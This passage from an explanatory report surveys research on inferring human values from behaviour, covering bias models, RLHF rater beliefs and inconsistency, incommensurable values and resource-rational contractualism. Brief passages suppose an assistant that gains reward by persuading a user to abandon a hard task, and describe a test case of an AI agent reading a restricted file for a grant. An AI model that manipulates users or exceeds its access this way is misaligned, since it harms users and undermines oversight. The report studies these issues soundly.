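Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person faces. The constant c measures how strongly the probabilities of actions change when the values change.

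For two options and β = 1, c can be as high as 0.25 if the utility gap is always close to zero, but only about 0.045 if the gap can reach 3. If the model predicts that someone will choose cake 66% of the time and they actually choose it 73% of the time, D is about 0.01. The squared error is then at most about 0.08 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. The guarantee is weaker for strong preferences because someone who nearly always picks the same option reveals little about how much better it is.

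Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over events. In each case, a small error in the model led to a small error in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and had a program infer the pad's location from how they flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-optimal flying put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers blended the program's model with one trained to imitate the players, its estimates steadily improved.

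This is encouraging, but the program had only one number to infer, and the blending moved its model directly towards the players' real behaviour. Researchers who study human biases may instead improve one part of a model while another part stays wrong.

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every utility leaves a person's preferences unchanged but counts as a large error, while changing a utility from 0.01 to −0.01 counts as a tiny one even though it reverses a preference. They also object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limits and give a simple navigation problem in which their extra assumption fails. They warn that anyone relying on the guarantee in such a case could make a disastrous inference without noticing.

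The two sets of results are compatible. A better model of the person will probably give better answers when a task has a few well-defined unknowns, such as the position of a landing pad. But if almost any utility function is possible, an observer needs other evidence to rule out functions like the one in the last row of the loan table.

### Irrational people can be more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's values are often easier to learn than a perfectly rational person's, if the observer knows exactly how the person errs. A perfectly rational cake lover buys cake every evening, whether it is worth 1 more to them than no cake or 5 more. A cake lover who makes random errors buys it 73% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so how often they buy it shows how strong the preference is.

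Chan and colleagues simulated people in 20 small invented environments, because they could not have checked the values inferred from real people. They tried eight types of error, including optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness, at different strengths. With enough data, seven of the eight types revealed more about the simulated person's values than rational behaviour did, at least at some strength. The exception was the type based on prospect theory.

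The researchers then simulated a driver merging into traffic who cared about speed to one of four degrees. The table shows what programs could infer from drivers who planned different numbers of steps ahead. The middle column is converted from their measure of error, and a program that learned nothing would score 25%. The last column comes from a different program, and a perfect answer would score 1.

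| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true values | Similarity of inferred and true values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their values. Drivers with shorter plans left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged, so their values were easier to identify. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

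The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the program treated these biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had kept its starting beliefs. For example, if the dieter who bought cake on seven evenings in ten was giving in to temptation, the probability the program assigned to the dieter's true values fell from 50% to about 2%.

Approximate models did much better. In many cases, a program given the right type of bias but the wrong strength still outperformed one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modelling a short-sighted person as short-sighted also helped, even when the program used the wrong formula. This is good evidence for modelling the most important biases, even roughly, at least when a person has only one, as each simulated person did.

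### Learning the biases from data

If hand-written models are risky, a program might instead learn people's biases from their behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this using demonstrations from several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge of them. Chan and colleagues report that the benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed this to their neural network being less reliable than exact planning.

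A better network might therefore help, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the program would still need a further assumption. For instance, using several tasks helps only if a person's biases are the same in all of them.

### People who are still learning what they like

Most of these methods assume that the way a person makes decisions doesn't change over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning which choices suit them, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. An observer who assumes the early choices reflect settled preferences will misjudge what the viewer likes.

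They analyse two kinds of learner mathematically. The first is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not knowing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can do well by guessing that the learner's last choice is the best option. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better that option is than the others, because someone who has settled on watching thrillers no longer shows whether they mildly dislike comedies or hate them.

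The other learner is Boltzmann-rational, and its estimates of each option's value gradually become accurate. It keeps choosing every option now and then, so the observer can recover the values from how often it chooses each one. For example, suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies to a viewer with β = 1. The viewer chooses at random for the first ten films and then picks thrillers 73% of the time. An observer who counts every choice would typically infer a gap in value of 0 after ten films, 0.89 after a hundred and 0.99 after a thousand.

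The early mistakes fade because the viewer eventually learns the truth, but not everyone does. If a dieter's regret comes months after the cake, the dieter may never connect the two, and a longer record of the dieter's choices would then contain more of the same mistake.

### What raters believe about the system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains systems on people's judgements, a rater's stated preference can also depend on how capable the rater thinks the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the car is clumsy, training it on that preference could cause it to drive off the cliff.

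To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers showed some participants a video of a car driving well and others one of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither video. Every participant then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 46 participants in each group, and they compared the groups using only answers given with extreme confidence.

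People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. So the study is modest evidence that beliefs about a system change people's preferences, and it doesn't show how far ordinary raters' beliefs distort their answers. But a reward model trained on these comparisons would treat the gap between the groups as a difference in how much they value safety, even though the researchers had assigned the videos at random.

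Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of what the system currently does. They warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate raters by hiding the system's failures.

### Wrong costs in a resource-rational model

A resource-rational model can explain many errors that a Boltzmann-rational model would count as preferences. But it also relies on further assumptions that can be wrong, such as the cost of thinking, the person's default behaviour and the strategies the person can use.

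The shopper who grabs the usual crackers could find crackers worth 2 more by reading the labels, but would count the effort as a loss of 3. If an observer assumes the effort is a loss of only 1, the observer will infer that the improvement is worth less than 1 to the shopper. An assistant relying on that inference wouldn't compare the labels for a fee of 1, although the shopper would gain by it. Overestimating the effort leads the observer to infer a desire that doesn't exist. An observer who counts reading labels as hard work will think that someone who enjoys it cares a great deal about crackers.

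An observer who is wrong about a person's default can infer the opposite of their actual preference. In an earlier example, cake was worth 1 more to the person than no cake, but their default was to buy it only one evening in ten, so they bought it 23% of the time. The table shows what an observer would infer from that 23% under different assumptions about the default, with β = 1.

| Assumed default chance of buying | Inferred value of cake |
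|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.2 |
| 30% | −0.4 |
| 50% (the Boltzmann formula) | −1.2 |

An observer who overestimates the default by 20 percentage points concludes that the person would rather not have cake. The purchase record can't correct this mistake, because every row predicts purchases on exactly 23% of evenings.

The inferred values can also be wrong when the model leaves out a strategy that people use. In the betting game of Krueger and colleagues, some players took the first bet that paid enough in the most likely outcome. A program written before psychologists knew of this strategy might have assumed that players check every payoff they care about, and so inferred that these players didn't care what happened in the less likely outcomes. Similarly, in Banerjee and colleagues' icy-road test, a program that did not model attention mistook a driver's oversight for a liking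 for ice.

These errors matter even if people are close to resource-rational, because the observer still has to know which resources are scarce for them. This is another reason to measure those limits independently.

### Keeping several models in play

An observer who isn't sure which model is right can give each one a probability instead of choosing one. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and a program has to infer how much she values finishing. A rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. Alice puts it off until the last possible day.

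One program assumed that Alice was rational apart from random error. After she had waited for six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she did finish, it attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate went back to roughly where it had started. Another program allowed for the possibility that Alice discounted the future hyperbolically, as in the dieter's temptation. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring. An assistant using the second program would still have had reason to remind her about the deadline on day seven.

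An observer can also use its uncertainty to work out what evidence to look for next. Suppose an observer of the cake buyer considers defaults of 10% and 30% equally likely, so that cake is worth either 1.0 or −0.4. More purchases at the same bakery will never distinguish these two possibilities. But if the person moves to a new town, where they have no habits yet, the first possibility predicts cake on about 73% of evenings and the second on about 41%. Seven purchases in the first ten evenings would favour the first by about 5 to 1. Until then, the assistant could ask before buying cake.

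This protection covers only the models on the list. If none of them is right, Bayes's rule still moves the observer towards whichever predicts best, and that model can have the wrong values, as in the example of the 99 days of boring work. An observer who considered temptation, habit and false beliefs, but not the possibility that the bakery took only cash, would become steadily more confident that the dieter didn't want cake.

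## Can human values be written as the utility function these models need?

Even if a program had a perfect model of how the dieter thinks, the utility function it inferred from the dieter's behaviour could represent the dieter's values only if those values can be expressed as one number for each outcome. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that human values often can't be, although they think resource-rational models are the best available account of how people's decisions fall short of perfect rationality.

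### Why they favour resource-rational models

One objection to the Boltzmann-rational model is that it leaves out systematic error. Hand-written lists of biases can be incomplete, and a program that learns biases from data needs some limit on which errors to consider.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality can provide this limit. Researchers can use it to form hypotheses about which errors to expect, such as relying on habit instead of planning when time is short, and then test whether people make them. Programmers can build it in as a prior that favours ways of thinking that use less computation and simpler representations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also find the approach morally attractive because researchers who use it look for people's purposes instead of the simplest mechanism behind their behaviour, forgive mistakes, and give more weight to decisions made after longer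 thought.

They claim only that this "may avoid" the problem of telling values from mistakes, and they are right to be cautious. The prior doesn't make the greedy pair less likely, in which the dieter wants to do exactly what they do, because acting on those wants takes hardly any thought and always succeeds. The prior also assumes that people's thinking has adapted to their own goals and not just to what evolution selected for. And as Huck's case showed, longer thought doesn't always deserve more weight.

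### Values without an exchange rate

Even with the right prior, a program must assume that the person is maximising something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they can't be measured on a common scale, and the resulting lack of a preference is called a preferential gap.

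A small improvement can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. If staying and moving were tied, a little extra money for moving would make the person choose to move. Someone with a gap would still be torn between staying and moving with the money, even though they would rather move with the money than without it. No utility function can represent this by treating "torn" as "equal", because staying would then have the same utility as both moving with the money and moving without it, even though the person prefers the first.

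The following table gives each option invented scores for freedom and security. The person thinks a unit of freedom could reasonably be worth anything from half a unit to two units of security, and prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher total value at every rate in that range.

| Option | Freedom | Security | Total at rate 0.5 | Total at rate 1 | Total at rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
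| stay | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| move | 3 | 7 | 8.5 | 10 | 13 |
| move with extra money | 3 | 8 | 9.5 | 11 | 14 |

Staying scores higher than both kinds of move at a rate of 2 and lower than both at 0.5, so the person has no preference between staying and either move. Moving with the money scores higher than moving without it at every rate. A single utility function has to use one rate. At a rate of 1, staying and moving without the money tie, and the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that the extra money will raise the chance of moving from 50% to 73%. An assistant that maximised this function would recommend emigrating for one unit of security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people towards particular careers or forms of society in this way, before they have decided what they prefer.

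One argument for ruling out such gaps is that other people could exploit them. Someone who holds the offer to move with extra money might swap it for staying, because they prefer neither, and then swap staying for moving without the money, which is worse than what they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Elliott Thornley, that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. The second swap breaks that rule, so the person refuses it, and their preferences can stay incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete.

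### Preferences made on the spot

A utility function also leaves out people's reasons. Two people might turn down the same job at a tobacco company, one because cigarettes kill and the other because of the long commute. A program could assign the job the same low utility for both, but only the second person would change their mind if the company let them work from home.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as something people construct from more basic values, such as health, honesty or beauty. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately by each value that seems relevant. They then weigh these evaluations against each other as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they choose an action based on whatever ranking results.

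The resource-rational models in this report mostly describe the third stage, or the effort of estimating a value that already exists. If the weighing in the second stage depends on context, a program can recover someone's ranking perfectly in one context and be wrong about it in the next. Someone who has just heard about a journalist's arrest may weigh freedom more heavily than someone who has just opened a gas bill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that decisions alone reveal too little about the first stage. They suggest using language models, which have learned roughly how people apply words like "helpful", as one part of a more structured model of the person.

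The reward functions common in machine learning also have trouble representing the value of keeping a promise, because they score each moment separately and add up the scores. If a borrower promises on Monday to return a book on Friday, Friday's reward can reflect the promise only if a programmer includes it in the description of Friday. A utility function over whole histories can take Monday's promise into account, but it also allows trivial functions that, like the one in the greedy pair, reward whatever the person did.

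### What people do in their roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people have different goals and obligations as parents and as workers, so behaviour in one role is a poor guide to the other. A referee who awards a penalty against the team she supports is following the standards of her role, and we may learn little from those standards about what she wants as a fan. An observer who inferred her wishes from the penalty would conclude that she wanted her team to lose.

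They also conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its own role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Its target would no longer be anyone's utility function, although a good assistant would still need to know a lot about what its user wants.

Simply giving the system a different reward function for each task doesn't achieve this. Suppose an assistant can earn a reward of 10 for tidying a calendar and at most 3 for planning a difficult trip. If it adds up its rewards across tasks, it gains at least 7 by persuading the user to forget the trip and ask about the calendar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system complete preferences about how to do the tasks it receives, and none about which tasks it receives. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

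### What utility functions are good for

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call utility functions approximations "at best", but also explain why approximations are useful. A complete list of someone's preferences among 20 flats would contain 190 comparisons and give no guidance about a twenty-first. A score for rent, a score for the commute and a rate for trading one against the other would cover all the flats, including new ones. Any richer representation also has to be compact enough to learn and use.

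People do make such trade-offs within a single context. Someone choosing a flat can usually balance rent against travel. A utility function is therefore a reasonable model for narrow tasks, such as choosing between the Google Maps routes described earlier, where the same few considerations come up on every trip.

A defender could go further and make the exchange rate uncertain. An assistant that considered every rate between 0.5 and 2 possible would have good reason to ask before recommending emigration, so until the person answered, it would behave much as if it recognised the gap. If the person then decides to stay, the assistant will infer that their rate is above 1 and will favour freedom over security in later decisions. That inference is right if the person had a fixed rate all along, but unjustified if they were torn and chose only because they had to.

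### Raters who contradict themselves

Constructed preferences could be a serious problem for language models because developers train them on people's judgements of answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these judgements don't reflect genuine preferences. Some may be non-attitudes, which are judgements from people with no opinion. Others may express preferences that raters construct on the spot, or result from misreading the task.

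They examined two datasets. In PRISM, people score a model's answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

PRISM contains a few cases in which the same person scored the same answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in doing the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based the classification partly on whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so it isn't independent evidence that the raters didn't care.

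These cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a wider comparison, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But in just over half of those 136 pairs, the answers were not identical, so a difference in score could be reasonable.

One researcher picked out three pairs of prompts from PluriHarms that made the same request in different words. A person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater gave the two versions 100 and 0. Rewording that request also lowered its average rating from 79.6 to 64.7, while the averages for the other two pairs barely moved. Hiring more raters would average out the differences between a person's two ratings for those other pairs, but it would not remove the effect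 of wording on the reactor prompts.

### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues then divided the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above the midpoint. They report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts.

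The paper's summary describes the 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, but the analysis behind it compares the two halves. If the halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing one would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. An appendix also reports the reversals differently, as 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the other half.

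The measure of consistency is a bigger problem. It takes a rater's variance across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divides it by the variance expected if the prompts had been grouped at random. It doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose one rater gives every self-harm prompt between 85 and 95, while another gives 10 to a question about supporting a friend and 95 to a request for instructions. If both vary equally across the rest of the dataset, the second rater counts as less consistent, even if they would give each prompt the same score next month.

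The second rater also has a lower average, so careful distinctions could help explain why "inconsistent" raters seem more permissive. The reversals are good evidence that harm judgements depend on which raters a developer keeps, but they do little to show that the excluded raters had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

### Limited attention or no preference?

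A resource-rational model offers another explanation of the scores of 87 and 54. The neutral answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive. Someone with a settled view of how much each quality matters might notice only one of them each time if they were in a hurry. With enough time to consider both, they might give about 70 every time. Someone without a settled view could think for an hour and still give 87 or 54, depending on which quality came to mind first.

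Ghafouri and colleagues reply to a related objection, that raters were not paying attention. They say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and depend on wording and content. This is evidence against pure carelessness, but a rater with limited cognitive resources who is trying hard could show the same pattern. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly varying raters' time and pay, and repeating items in different words a few weeks later.

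| Change to the task | Settled preference, limited attention | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|
| more time and higher pay | a person's repeated ratings move closer together | ratings stay far apart, or depend on what the person considers first |
| both qualities pointed out before rating | different wordings get similar scores | wording and order still matter |
| a "no opinion" option | few people use it on questions they understand | many people use it |

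No single row is decisive. Someone with limited attention might choose "no opinion" to save effort, and someone without a preference might remember an earlier answer and repeat it. Extra time could also help a person form a new preference. To check for this, the experimenters could give two groups different considerations first and compare their scores. If everyone became consistent but the groups settled on different scores, the thinking would have created or at least shaped their preferences.

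The two explanations may amount to the same thing for the reply to "Hello". If a rater doesn't care how a model responds to a greeting, entering an arbitrary number is the best use of their time.

Surveys give some reason to take seriously the possibility that people lack preferences on some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to the answers they had given months earlier. They acknowledge that comparing two specific answers from a language model is often easier than answering such questions. To find unstable ratings, they suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Developers would still have to vary raters' time or pay to learn what causes the instability.

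### Inferring values from other values

People also have many values that no rating or choice has revealed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had a chance to show this preference, but we can confidently attribute it even to a stranger, because a scorpion threatens other things that almost everyone wants, such as staying healthy.

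His proposal is that many values support one another as means and ends, so a program can infer some from others. He writes the total value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact on another outcome xᵢ is the difference that o makes to its expected value, according to the person's own beliefs.

In his main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she considers flu 100 units worse than no flu, and believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.12 × 100 = 12 units to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

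A program can also work in the other direction. If the time and discomfort of the appointment amount to a loss of 3 units for Miriam and she goes anyway, avoiding flu must be worth at least 3/0.12 = 25 units to her. The program can then predict that a mask she believes would cut her risk by a further 4 percentage points is worth at least 1 unit to her, although it has no record of her choosing a mask. A program that recorded only that Miriam likes being vaccinated couldn't make this prediction, and might keep booking appointments for her after she became immune.

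De Font-Reaulx blames the common use of bare utility functions, which rank being vaccinated and being free of flu without recording that Miriam wants the vaccination to avoid flu. The criticism applies to a reward model that scores each answer without recording the reason. It doesn't apply to every method in this report. Evans and colleagues, for instance, inferred an agent's beliefs along with its utilities.

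Inferring ends from means is less reliable than the example suggests. Miriam may want the vaccine to protect her grandfather or because her employer requires it. A program could distinguish these ends by observing what she does when her grandfather is away or when she changes jobs, but each test assumes something about her beliefs. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly all of a person's ends support the same choice. A dieter values both pleasure and health, and knowing that cake gives pleasure but harms health doesn't reveal how the dieter would trade them off. De Font-Reaulx's proposal can explain where a preference comes from, but it can't represent a preferential gap because it puts all values on one scale.

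He also leaves open what to do about values that depend on false beliefs. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, a program could correctly infer both the desire and the false belief, but its designers would still have to decide whether it should help that person buy cigarettes.

### Approximating what people would agree to

Even an assistant that knows what each person wants needs a way to decide what to do when their values conflict. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms can take a lot of time and information. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system should approximate them, and put in more effort only when a better approximation is worth it.

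The cheapest method is to follow an existing rule, which often stores the result of an earlier agreement. A more expensive one is to simulate a negotiation between the people affected, and the most expensive is to bring them together. The system chooses the method m that maximises

E[Π Δuᵢ(x_m) − C(m, x_m)]

Here x_m is the arrangement the method recommends, Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it compared with no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. The symbol Π means that the system multiplies the gains, which favours arrangements that benefit everyone. Gains of 4 and 4 give 16, while gains of 7 and 1 give only 7.

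For example, suppose we score each option by multiplying two neighbours' gains and subtracting a penalty. A rule that gives them 3 each, with a penalty of 0.1, scores 8.9. A simulated negotiation that finds an arrangement giving them 4 each, with a penalty of 2, scores 14, so negotiating is better. If every gain were a tenth as large and the penalties stayed the same, the scores would be about 0 and −1.8, and the rule would be better.

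The formula's result depends on the scale used for each person's utilities. If the system divided only the second neighbour's numbers by ten, the totals would be 0.8 for the rule and −0.4 for the negotiation, so it would switch to the rule, even though dividing all of a person's utilities by ten doesn't change what that person wants. Multiplying gains normally avoids this problem, because rescaling one person's utilities changes the product for every arrangement by the same factor, but subtracting a cost brings it back. The system therefore needs a meaningful common scale for utilities and costs, which is hard to justify if even one person's values don't share a scale. Levine and colleagues say that much of their approach could work with a different idea of what makes an agreement good.

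They tested it by giving four language models one of four prompts: decide without guidance, apply rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between rules and negotiation depending on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. They developed the prompts on 130 cases in which a stranger offers a man named Hank money to interfere with an absent neighbour's property. In an easy case, Hank would get ten cents for pouring concrete down the neighbour's drains. In a hard one, he would get $1 million for replacing one of the neighbour's flowers with a plastic one, and could presumably share the money with the neighbour.

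The main test had 240 cases about AI agents, half easy and half hard. In one hard case, an AI research assistant could win a $1 million grant for its team by reading a colleague's restricted file, which a permissions mistake had left open.

With every prompt, the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, models that applied rules were often wrong, while models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but produced the most text. Models that chose their own method fell between the two in both accuracy and length. Being able to choose a method helped o4-mini, the smallest of the four models, the most.

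The results show that a prompt can make a model spend more effort on some cases than on others, but they are much weaker evidence that the extra effort improves moral judgement. Levine and colleagues decided the right answers themselves, according to what would benefit everyone, and then told the negotiating models to look for exactly that. In every hard case, the right answer was to break the rule. The test needed unusual, high-stakes cases in which the rule should still hold, such as a $1 million grant that depended on reading confidential patient records. Without them, we can't tell whether a model recognises a justified exception or just breaks rules when the reward is large.

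Levine and colleagues' proposal uses resource rationality differently from the rest of this report. In the dieter example, a program accounts for the dieter's limits to infer what the dieter wants. In the proposal, the limits are the AI system's own, and they determine how long it should spend working out what people would accept. The system needs those people's utilities, or estimates of them, before it can simulate a negotiation, and the proposal doesn't provide a way to infer them from behaviour.

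The two uses are most alike when a system has to interpret a rule. A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" probably stands for a rough agreement to keep the road clear for emergencies. A system that applied this agreement might let through an ordinary car carrying a doctor to an accident, and turn away an ambulance whose driver was visiting a friend. Levine and colleagues also describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A system that had been told of the agreement could allow the party. If it only predicted that they would agree, it could allow a party that kept awake a neighbour who had never wanted it.
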